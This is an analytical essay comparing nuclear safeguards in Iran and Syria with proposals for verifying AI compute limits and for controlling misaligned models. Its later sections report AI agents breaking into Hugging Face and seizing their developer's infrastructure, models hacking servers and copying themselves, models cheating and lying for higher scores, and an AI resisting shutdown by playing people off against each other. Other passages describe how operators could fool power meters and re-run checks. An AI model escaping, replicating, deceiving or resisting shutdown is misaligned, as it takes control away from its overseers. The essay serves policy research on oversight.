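Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. Until it resumes, the IAEA can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Also in February 2021, Iran stopped following a rule that requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. That rule replaced the 180-day rule that Iran had cited to defend its silence about Natanz, and it can add years of warning if states obey it.

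### Iran without inspectors

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg.

That is enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Most of the enrichment work is already done, so going from 60% to 90% takes only about 60 SWU per bomb, compared with 5,000 from natural uranium. Five hundred simple centrifuges, a tenth as many as in the plant described earlier, could enrich enough for one bomb in about six weeks. Losing track of the uranium also makes a secret plant much harder to find, because the plant can be so small.

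Satellite images have given some clues to where the uranium went. On 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing, a satellite photographed a truck with 18 containers at a tunnel entrance near Isfahan. Diaz-Maurin, in *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes*, calculated that the truck could have carried up to 540 kg of highly enriched uranium, possibly Iran's whole stock. At 30 kg a container, the 440.9 kg would fit in 15 of them. Other analysts were less sure. Some told Balluffier (2026), for *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, that the containers could have held other nuclear materials, or that Iran might have staged the delivery to mislead observers.

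The uranium explanation is the most plausible, since the IAEA says Iran stored 20% and 60% enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. But the image shows only the outside of 18 containers on one day, so it can't show whether they were full or were moved again.

In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect the uranium. Iran refused the same day. The agency had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow, but wrote that it couldn't confirm the "nature and purpose" of the work without access. Images were much more useful for assessing damage. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency used them to establish that the entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged and that a heavy-water plant had been badly hit.

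Iran has also filled the Isfahan tunnel entrances with soil, probably to protect them from air strikes or a commando raid, according to Annahar's *Iran buries tunnel entrances at Isfahan nuclear complex amid security concerns*. This helps analysts a little, because as long as the soil stays undisturbed, nobody has driven anything out through those entrances. Analysts still can't tell from the soil what left before Iran buried the entrances, or whether anything has left through exits that outsiders don't know of.

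On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places it inside the same tunnels. Diplomats believe that too, but nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed it.

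By November 2026, inspectors had not accounted for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months, against a goal of one month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the agency had also lost track of about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had said in June that most people thought the stockpile was still near Isfahan. ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026) reported that on 18 November he told reporters the agency couldn't say where it was or what had happened to it.

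Iran says it can't resume normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, and the IAEA insists that a state can't suspend its obligations. Still, military action has twice followed the agency's findings. A state asked to give inspectors the addresses of its AI datacenters would also worry that inspections could serve as cover for strikes.

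### No dust in a datacenter

Computing leaves nothing like the particles at Al Kibar. A chip used in a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and the heat from the run has dissipated. The run produces a file of weights, which the owner can copy to a drive and delete from the site. The main remaining evidence is in computer logs, which the owner controls, and in the memories of the staff.

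Inspectors could at least settle whether a building held AI chips or ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart think that countries could start inspections immediately if they granted access. Inspectors would count the chips at declared datacenters and install cameras to check that none left. They wouldn't need to open every server. If 1% of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s were dummies, like the ones in the Supermicro smuggling case, and inspectors opened 300 at random, the chance of finding no dummies would be

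0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Inspectors would have to reach an undeclared site quickly. Syria had nine months to clear Al Kibar and still left uranium behind. But with two weeks' notice, the owner of a secret cluster could truck the chips away, and inspectors would find a large power supply, cooling equipment and empty racks. They could tell from these how much computing the building could support, but not what it had been used for. Satellites or cameras might have recorded the trucks.

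### Accounting for chip time

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can try to account for the chips' time, which researchers call compute accounting. Under the proposals, the owner would declare each chip's work, and verifiers would check the declarations and then assess whether the unexplained time was enough to break the rules.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 9 million chip-days. At the training speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 230,000 chip-days, or 2.6% of the total. A run of 10²⁴ takes only 0.26%. Faults and gaps between jobs can easily leave a larger share of chip-days idle, so an honest operator would need a way to prove that the chips it reported as idle were idle.

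*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes six largely independent layers of checks that could supply this kind of proof. The table combines its proposals with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Check | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Can't reveal what the chips compute | Could start now |
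| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing a site does | Unsolved technical problems | Needs research; could fit existing chips |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Both sides must trust the device | Needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Needs a datacenter that both sides trust | Needs research |
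| Security features in the chip | A detailed record of each chip's work | States may not trust the supplier | Needs research; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Hard for other countries to check | Already exists |

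Re-running declared work could catch a false declaration. A developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Verifiers would pick one copy at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check that they arrived at almost the same weights as the next saved copy. They would need to repeat only a small part of the run, but because they would be using the developer's code and data, the work would have to happen in a datacenter that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult.

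A developer could also overstate the computing a real job needs, for example by declaring code so inefficient that the job takes 10,000 chips when 8,000 would do. The re-run would match, and the developer could use the other 2,000 chips' worth of time for something else. To catch this, verifiers would need to know how fast the job should run and how much power it should draw. Baker and his co-authors list this among the unsolved problems, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run.

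Other checks would put a trusted device beside each chip. One design, FlexHEG, encloses the chip with a secure processor that can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. The enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and his co-authors still listed designing suitable network taps as an open task. They expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around all the devices on or attached to chips.

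### Can anyone tell training from inference?

Training and inference use electricity differently, at least when nobody is disguising the workload. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so the site's power draw jumps up and down. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. Power use for inference depends more on customer demand, which is higher during the day.

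A power meter could probably identify an honest operator's training run, but a dishonest operator could change the pattern of power use. Operators already smooth out power swings to protect the electricity grid, sometimes by giving waiting chips pointless calculations to do, and a cheater could do the same. Scher and Thiergart judge that identifying chips' work from measurements such as power use is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the verifiers. It might be feasible if verifiers had temporary access to the code, because they could record how known jobs behave and compare later measurements with those records. Baker and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they discuss. The evidence that verifiers could tell training from inference therefore applies mostly to cooperative operators.

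Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. Inspectors could divide a datacenter into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link out. Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second. If its chips each generate 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, stored in about four bytes), the group needs about half a megabyte a second to send its answers. Training one model across many groups would require them to exchange updates to all its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one exchange would take

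2 × 10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 200,000 seconds,

or 2.3 days, instead of the few seconds that a training step might normally take. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps, as in the DiLoCo method, would bring this down to about 33 minutes a step, which is still far too slow. Researchers could compress the updates as well, so the limit would have to tighten as compression improved.

The bigger weakness is that training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. The attempts are mostly text, so the slow links could carry them. One group of chips could adjust the weights while hundreds of other groups produced attempts, and those groups would look to an inspector as if they were serving customers. Sending new weights to each group would still take 2.3 days,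 which would slow the project but not stop it. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may need to cover inference and the training that follows a model's first large run.

### Nuclear technology has two uses as well

Defenders of AI verification can reply that inspectors already deal with dual-use machines. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and inspectors take samples to find out which they are making. In January 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations.

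Nuclear inspection methods also took decades to develop, and would have looked hopeless if judged after their first few years. The IAEA opened in 1957, comprehensive safeguards agreements began in the 1970s, and routine environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol came only in the second half of the 1990s, after inspectors had missed Iraq's programme.

Uranium processing leaves particles whether or not anyone has agreed to inspections, so in 2008 the IAEA could investigate a building that Syria had started in 2001 and never declared. Computing leaves reliable evidence only if somebody installed meters, taps or secure chips beforehand. Those devices could eventually give inspectors far more information than particles do, since a good log would record every job. But they couldn't reveal what a cluster had done before an inspection agreement, or anything about a cluster that never had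 them.

To confirm a suspicion today, a government would mostly have to rely on people. Baker and his co-authors consider whistleblower programmes the simplest and most ready of their six layers, and they think interviews could expose a violation if staff members' accounts conflict. Neither method requires new technology, but both depend on reaching employees whom a secret project would have chosen for their loyalty.

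## Does finding facilities help once a misaligned model is deployed?

Finding facilities helps much less with controlling a finished AI model than with preventing its training, because the finished model is a file that a couple of servers can run. This matters most for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because the developers may not notice the problem until the model is in use. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to earn high scores, and that no available fix is reliable.

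The argument about facilities goes like this:

1. Satellites and records are good at revealing things that are large, fixed in place and slow to build.
2. Training a frontier model takes a facility like that.
3. Running a finished model doesn't.
4. So finding facilities constrains training far more than it constrains a model that already exists.

Analysts recognised large nuclear facilities, such as diffusion plants and silo fields, much more easily than centrifuge halls. The largest AI models also need enormous sites for training, but the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would draw less than 3 MW and might not stand out from above. Training still takes far more hardware than running a model, as a worked example shows.

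### The power a finished model needs

Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download. It stores each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, so the whole model takes up about 1 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill

10¹² bytes / (80 × 10⁹ bytes per chip) = 12.5 chips.

The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, which brings the number of chips to between 14 and 16. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running AI models, lists 16 H800s as the smallest setup. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same amount of memory.

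Sixteen chips at 1.3 kW each draw about 21 kW. Satellites reliably detect datacenters only above about 10 MW, nearly 500 times as much.

Other setups give similar results. According to the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, a later version of the model with 4-bit weights runs on eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s. In July 2026 Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 32 H100s. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, and the 32 chips together rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. AMD fitted the same model onto eight of its own newer chips. Both companies sell computing and want it to look easy, but they describe their setups in enough detail for customers to repeat them.

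Companies with many users spread a model over more chips than it needs to run. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each short piece of text, so the chips are efficient only when they handle many requests together. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) therefore describes a setup with 128 H200s. Someone hiding a copy could use fewer chips and accept the lower efficiency.

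| Setup | Chips | Power for the computers | Times smaller than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 in 4 bits, smallest setup | 8 H200s | 10 kW | 960 |
| Kimi K2 in 8 bits, smallest setup | 16 H800s | 21 kW | 480 |
| Kimi K3, Hyperstack's setup | 32 H100s | 42 kW | 240 |
| Kimi K2 serving many users | 128 H200s | 170 kW | 60 |
| Imaginary model of 10 trillion weights in 8 bits | 160 H100s | 210 kW | 48 |

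OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, so the last row is a guess at a model much larger than Kimi K2. The hardware to run it would still fit in two shipping containers.

### A file that anyone can copy

Enriching uranium for a second bomb takes as much work as for the first, but copying a 1 TB file of model weights over a gigabit internet connection takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an AI agent (a model that can use a computer by itself) with access to its own weights could copy them perfectly and start a new instance of itself.

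Copying also defeats the accounting that inspectors use to guard uranium, because the original file is still there and nothing is missing.

A company might notice the model file leaving, since cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. That is probably true in an ordinary office, but staff and software in an AI datacenter routinely move model files between servers, so one more transfer would be harder to spot.

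### Misbehaviour in a known building

A misaligned model can cause trouble from the datacenter where its developer already runs it, which is normally a large, legal facility with a public address. The chips there give off the same heat whether the model is helping customers or working against its operators, so overhead images would show nothing unusual.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

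Better satellite coverage would not have helped, because nobody was looking for a building. The case also shows that the danger can start before deployment, since OpenAI was still testing the model. The case was not a full escape, though. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI agents have already broken into other systems and out of a test environment, but classes full escape as still hypothetical.

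### Models that copy themselves

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could carry out the copying part of an escape. They instructed models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single A100 chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied an open Qwen model instead of themselves because they had no access to their own weights.

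In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

This is good evidence that models can do it and weak evidence that they soon will. Air and colleagues told the models what to do, and gave them targets with one easy weakness, no further defences and a powerful chip ready to use. For copies to multiply, each has to produce more than one other on average, and

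new copies per copy = targets tried × success rate.

At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to find more than three suitable targets, on average, to make one new copy. At 6%, the rate for a larger Qwen model on its third server in a row, it would need 17. Badly defended servers with a spare A100 are uncommon, and owners would be shutting down copies in the meantime.

Searching for facilities would be useless against a model running on household devices, which are very common and badly defended. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes tests that Anthropic published in October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the steps needed to spread to devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests with some of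 the security removed. Anthropic warned that a model spreading this way could not be switched off from one central point, though it expected the spread to be slow. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that Anthropic also ran one model, slowly, across 15 cheap television boxes. Fixing the devices' security, as Anthropic recommends, would do more than searching for facilities.

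A model the size of Kimi K2 couldn't run usefully on equipment like that. It needs a group of fast chips with fast links between them, and most of those are in datacenters. According to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside systems already set up to run powerful models. If he is right, the authorities would mostly be dealing with known buildings, and a list of them would be useful.

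### Many copies and further training

Defenders of facility monitoring can also point out that one hidden copy of a model is much less dangerous than a million. If 16 H100s can run 100 agents at once, a million agents would need 160,000 chips and about 210 MW of power. A single site that large would be easy to spot in satellite images.

But the agents don't have to be in one place, because, unlike chips in a training run, they can work together by exchanging only text. The same million agents could run at 100 sites of about 2 MW each, or on chips in other people's datacenters. The supply of chips limits how many agents can run, so tracking chips would help more than looking for buildings. The agents in this example would need less than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025.

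A hidden model that tried to improve itself would probably need more computing power. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier have to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. But he also cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, a scale he considers effectively undetectable.

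Adjusting an existing model can take little computing too. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues would ban post-training, the training that follows a model's first large run, above 10²³ operations. At the training speed assumed earlier, that is about 2,300 chip-days, so 16 H100s could reach the limit in five months. Sixteen chips would barely have enough memory, because training a model needs more than running it does. Even 100 chips, which would finish in a little over three weeks, could go unnoticed in a container.

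### Registers and the off switch

With a registry of datacenters, the authorities would know where to go if they had to switch a model off. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. They regard shutting down the whole facility as a reliable last resort, because an operator with all its chips in one building can cut the power from a single point.

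Cutting power to a datacenter that runs a misaligned model works if the operator cooperates. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. If the company refused, the realistic route would be through the courts. Cutting the grid connection would be an unreliable fallback, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept datacenters running after they lost the grid. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.

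A register could list each site's owner, its generators and the people able to turn them off, which would save hours in an emergency. But it wouldn't show which building was running the model. If a misaligned model might be on any 16 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, there are more than a million groups of chips to check. The developer and its cloud providers could quickly narrow the search for copies they had started, but not for one started without their knowledge.

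Switching off every possible site would stop everything else people were using those sites for, so officials would have to be very sure before doing it. A capable model could make it harder for them to be sure. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting a shutdown could play people off against each other, and that the public might not know whether the AI, the company or the government was to blame.

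So the register is most useful early, while the model is still at a few known sites and its developer wants to stop it. According to Albeu, engineers have so far contained the incidents that followed the Hugging Face case by switching the models off.

### Checking who rents the chips

A copy of the model that needs a datacenter could rent space in one, so cloud companies could refuse customers they can't identify. Only two of the eight proposals include identity checks. The evidence that these checks work comes from RepliBench, a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Playtech reports that models in the first round could start cloud servers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. That round is now old, and Air and colleagues' results for successive Claude models suggest that such limits can disappear quickly.

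Identity checks also don't stop a person from renting chips on the model's behalf, and Christiano expects that a capable model could recruit someone to do this. A $64-an-hour bill wouldn't look suspicious. The checks also don't cover a model that takes over an existing customer's servers, which is what Air and colleagues tested. The checks would still give investigators a name and an account to close, which satellite images can't provide.

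Governments could go further and require that declared chips run only approved models, one of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists. That would also catch copies running on stolen accounts, if the chips could enforce it. Most other proposals concentrate on bigger users. The checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out a copy running on 16 chips.

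### Stopping the training run

Finding facilities can help most before a misaligned model exists. Governments that spotted a new campus early might have more than a year to act, whereas copying the finished weights takes two hours. Christiano also proposes stopping early, arguing in an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise someone could steal a dangerous model, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

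This is a strong reason to look for training sites, and it holds even if every later method of control fails. But someone would have to decide that a run was too dangerous before seeing what it produced. The July agents ran on a model that its developer had thought safe enough to test. A rule that stopped all runs above a certain size would avoid that judgment, but it would also stop many harmless runs.

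It would also do nothing about models that already exist. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K2 since July 2025, and no search for buildings could find every drive that holds a copy.

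## Can facility monitoring replace watching people?

Monitoring facilities can greatly reduce the number of people governments have to watch, but not to zero. Nuclear controls have always covered some scientists, suppliers and buyers as well as plants. For AI, how many people governments must watch depends mainly on how few chips are enough to break the rules and on whether governments also restrict research.

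The argument for monitoring facilities instead of people draws on nuclear weapons. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works isn't enough to build one without the material, so governments that control the few plants that make it can ignore almost everyone who has studied physics. Likewise, if nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of scarce chips, governments that control the chips could ignore almost everyone who can program. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) follows this reasoning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty's thresholds as a way to stop superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use.

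The claim holds only while chips remain necessary and the number needed remains large.

### Whom nuclear controls watched

Export licensing made companies check their customers, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told each other about buyers they had refused. Intelligence agencies intercepted A.Q. Khan's messages and recruited someone inside his network. Informants gave the first tips about several of the secret sites.

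Governments also controlled what people with nuclear knowledge could do and say, and Scher and colleagues cite several examples as precedents for their own proposal. Under American export law, an employer may need a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated free speech. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, partly to keep other governments from hiring them.

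These measures intruded on people who held certain jobs or made certain purchases, but most citizens never noticed them. Bomb-makers still need about as much enriched uranium as they did decades ago, so governments had little reason to extend the measures to everyone else.

### Who falls under each threshold

The draft treaty would bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger datacenter and use them remotely.

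The draft also covers individual training runs. Anyone planning a run above 10²² operations would have to submit the code and data for review and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days, so a university group could need permission from two governments to train one model.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in other proposals. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would license large clusters and ban the very largest. Both measure clusters in operations per second. The approximate chip numbers in the table are based on an H100 doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the costs use the draft treaty's price per chip.

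| Proposal | Oversight of clusters starts at | Cost of that many chips | Ban on clusters starts at | Oversight of training starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | $500,000 | No fixed size | 10²² operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | $3 million | About 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s | $30 million | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁵ operations |

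A threshold of 1,000 chips would mostly affect cloud companies, AI developers and national supercomputing centres. At 100 chips it would probably also reach many start-ups and the larger universities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 datacenters worldwide above 0.1 MW, roughly the power 100 H100s need. Most of them contain ordinary servers, but inspectors would still have to rule them out.

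Even the 16-chip threshold leaves out nearly every individual, because few people own half a million dollars' worth of chips. But the draft's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a volunteer project that pooled 48 to 160 such computers could count as a cluster.

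The drafters rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more and useless for finding clusters of 100. For clusters of 16 chips, they expect domestic authorities to rely on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, stings and monitoring of the black market. They expect registration to take until the second year. Nobody has tested these judgments, but they imply that governments would find small clusters mostly by investigating people.

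### High or low?

Supporters of a high threshold can argue that it targets the projects that matter today. By Patel and Nishball's figures, 100 H100s would take about 11 years to train GPT-4. A rule that ignored clusters of that size would let researchers keep working without allowing anyone to secretly match even a 2023 model. It would also cost less to enforce, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to get more expensive as the threshold falls and more people become able to break the rules.

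The case for a low threshold is that training methods keep improving. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, after three years the same 100 chips could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in five months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress. Since nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, they prefer to start with a low threshold.

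A threshold that starts high would have to fall threefold a year to keep up, so the time it takes to reach a given size is

years = ln(starting size / final size) / ln 3.

The hardware needed to train a model of a given capability would fall from 1,000 H100s to 16 in about 3.8 years, and to a third of an H100, roughly a powerful home computer, in another 3.5. A high threshold would therefore keep monitoring narrow for a few years, giving governments time to develop better inspection methods or make models safer. If training methods kept improving at that rate, governments would then have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and letting the rule lapse.

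Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training. These restrictions would keep the chip threshold useful for longer, but governments would have to watch researchers to enforce them.

### Watching researchers

The number of people involved depends on how broadly an agreement defines forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI and that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main hardware companies, and up to tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues think governments could track many of the top researchers. They also suggest interviews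 and employment checks for people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in related areas. Their draft would also ban teaching or publishing prohibited research, so a vague definition could affect many lecturers and students.

In his June 2026 study of how to verify such restrictions, Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Only five of his 28 mechanisms check what declared chips are doing, and most of the others deal with people and organisations. To find secret projects, governments could interview researchers and people close to them, search homes and computers under international warrants, use lie detectors, or pose as recruiters for such projects to catch anyone willing to join. At known AI companies, they could install monitoring software on work devices or make staff work in rooms without their phones. Scher acknowledges that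 scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

Financial records are a less personal source. Intelligence agencies could look for payments that suggest chip rentals or hiring. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report transactions that might involve money laundering. This would affect few ordinary customers, since even 16 chips cost as much as a house. But it would miss careful buyers, who could use shell companies as the Khan network did.

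Monitoring chips can also involve monitoring many people. One of Scher's five chip mechanisms would use software to search everything users type into AI models, and everything the models produce, for forbidden research. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so this would be surveillance on a huge scale even though the equipment sat in a few datacenters. Many AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher wants the software to pass only suspicious cases to a human. But a government that could require a filter for AI research could add other subjects to it.

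Scher warns that careless versions of his mechanisms could enable political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their draft treaty could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have unprecedented power. This is a reason to accept some risk of surveillance if superintelligence is as close as they fear, but it doesn't show that the monitoring would stay narrow. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the minimum size of cluster the treaty covers or widen the definition of restricted research, and the change could last up to 30 days before it needed approval from the United States and China.

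Mulligan, the former CIA officer, says following one person around a city used to take several teams, so even rich governments had to choose their targets. He expects AI to do much of that work by searching camera footage and recognising faces. As surveillance gets easier, people will depend more on the law to protect them from it.

AI could also make watching researchers less useful. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect.

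### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower schemes fall between monitoring facilities and watching people, because governments wait for someone who already knows about a violation to come forward. Scher regards them as minimally invasive and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five protect whistleblowers, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and two monitor where researchers work.

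The usual model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which gives them 10–30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A secret government project wouldn't pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards.

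The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports, and members would offer asylum and safe travel.

The chance that somebody talks depends on the size of the project. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

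1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20 people, the chance is 18%. It would be lower in practice for staff whom a government had chosen for their loyalty, and Wasil and colleagues note that a state could physically stop employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give frightened employees a chance to speak but also put many innocent people through questioning.

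Asylum protects only informants who can leave the country. Mordechai Vanunu, who photographed Israel's underground plutonium plant, spent 18 years in prison. The cameras that worry Mulligan would also make secret meetings more dangerous. But Mulligan expects informants in AI projects to be unusually willing, because many people who work on AI are uneasy about what it might do.

### What published images expose

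Satellite images reveal little about individuals. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a person seen from above fills about two pixels, so analysts can count the cars outside a building but can't recognise anyone. People lose more privacy when analysts combine images with what they have posted online. The European technician whose GPS track led Jeffrey Lewis to a building in Tehran probably never expected a weapons researcher to write to him about it.

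A public accusation can also put the people inside a building in danger. The cotton-spinning mill at Hasakah, Syria, was suspected of being a centrifuge plant after Israel had bombed a Syrian reactor. Analysts can reduce this risk by checking a suspicion privately with inspectors or local sources before they publish it.

For site owners, the main drawback of monitoring is the security risk. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a small number of known buildings, partly so that governments could disable them more easily if a country broke the agreement. A list of those buildings would also help a saboteur, especially if it showed the substations and cooling units. Publishing images of most American datacenters adds little to this risk, since companies announce the sites and permits describe the equipment. Publishing images of military sites could add more. Until 2020, American rules barred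 US satellite companies from selling images of Israel sharper than about two metres.

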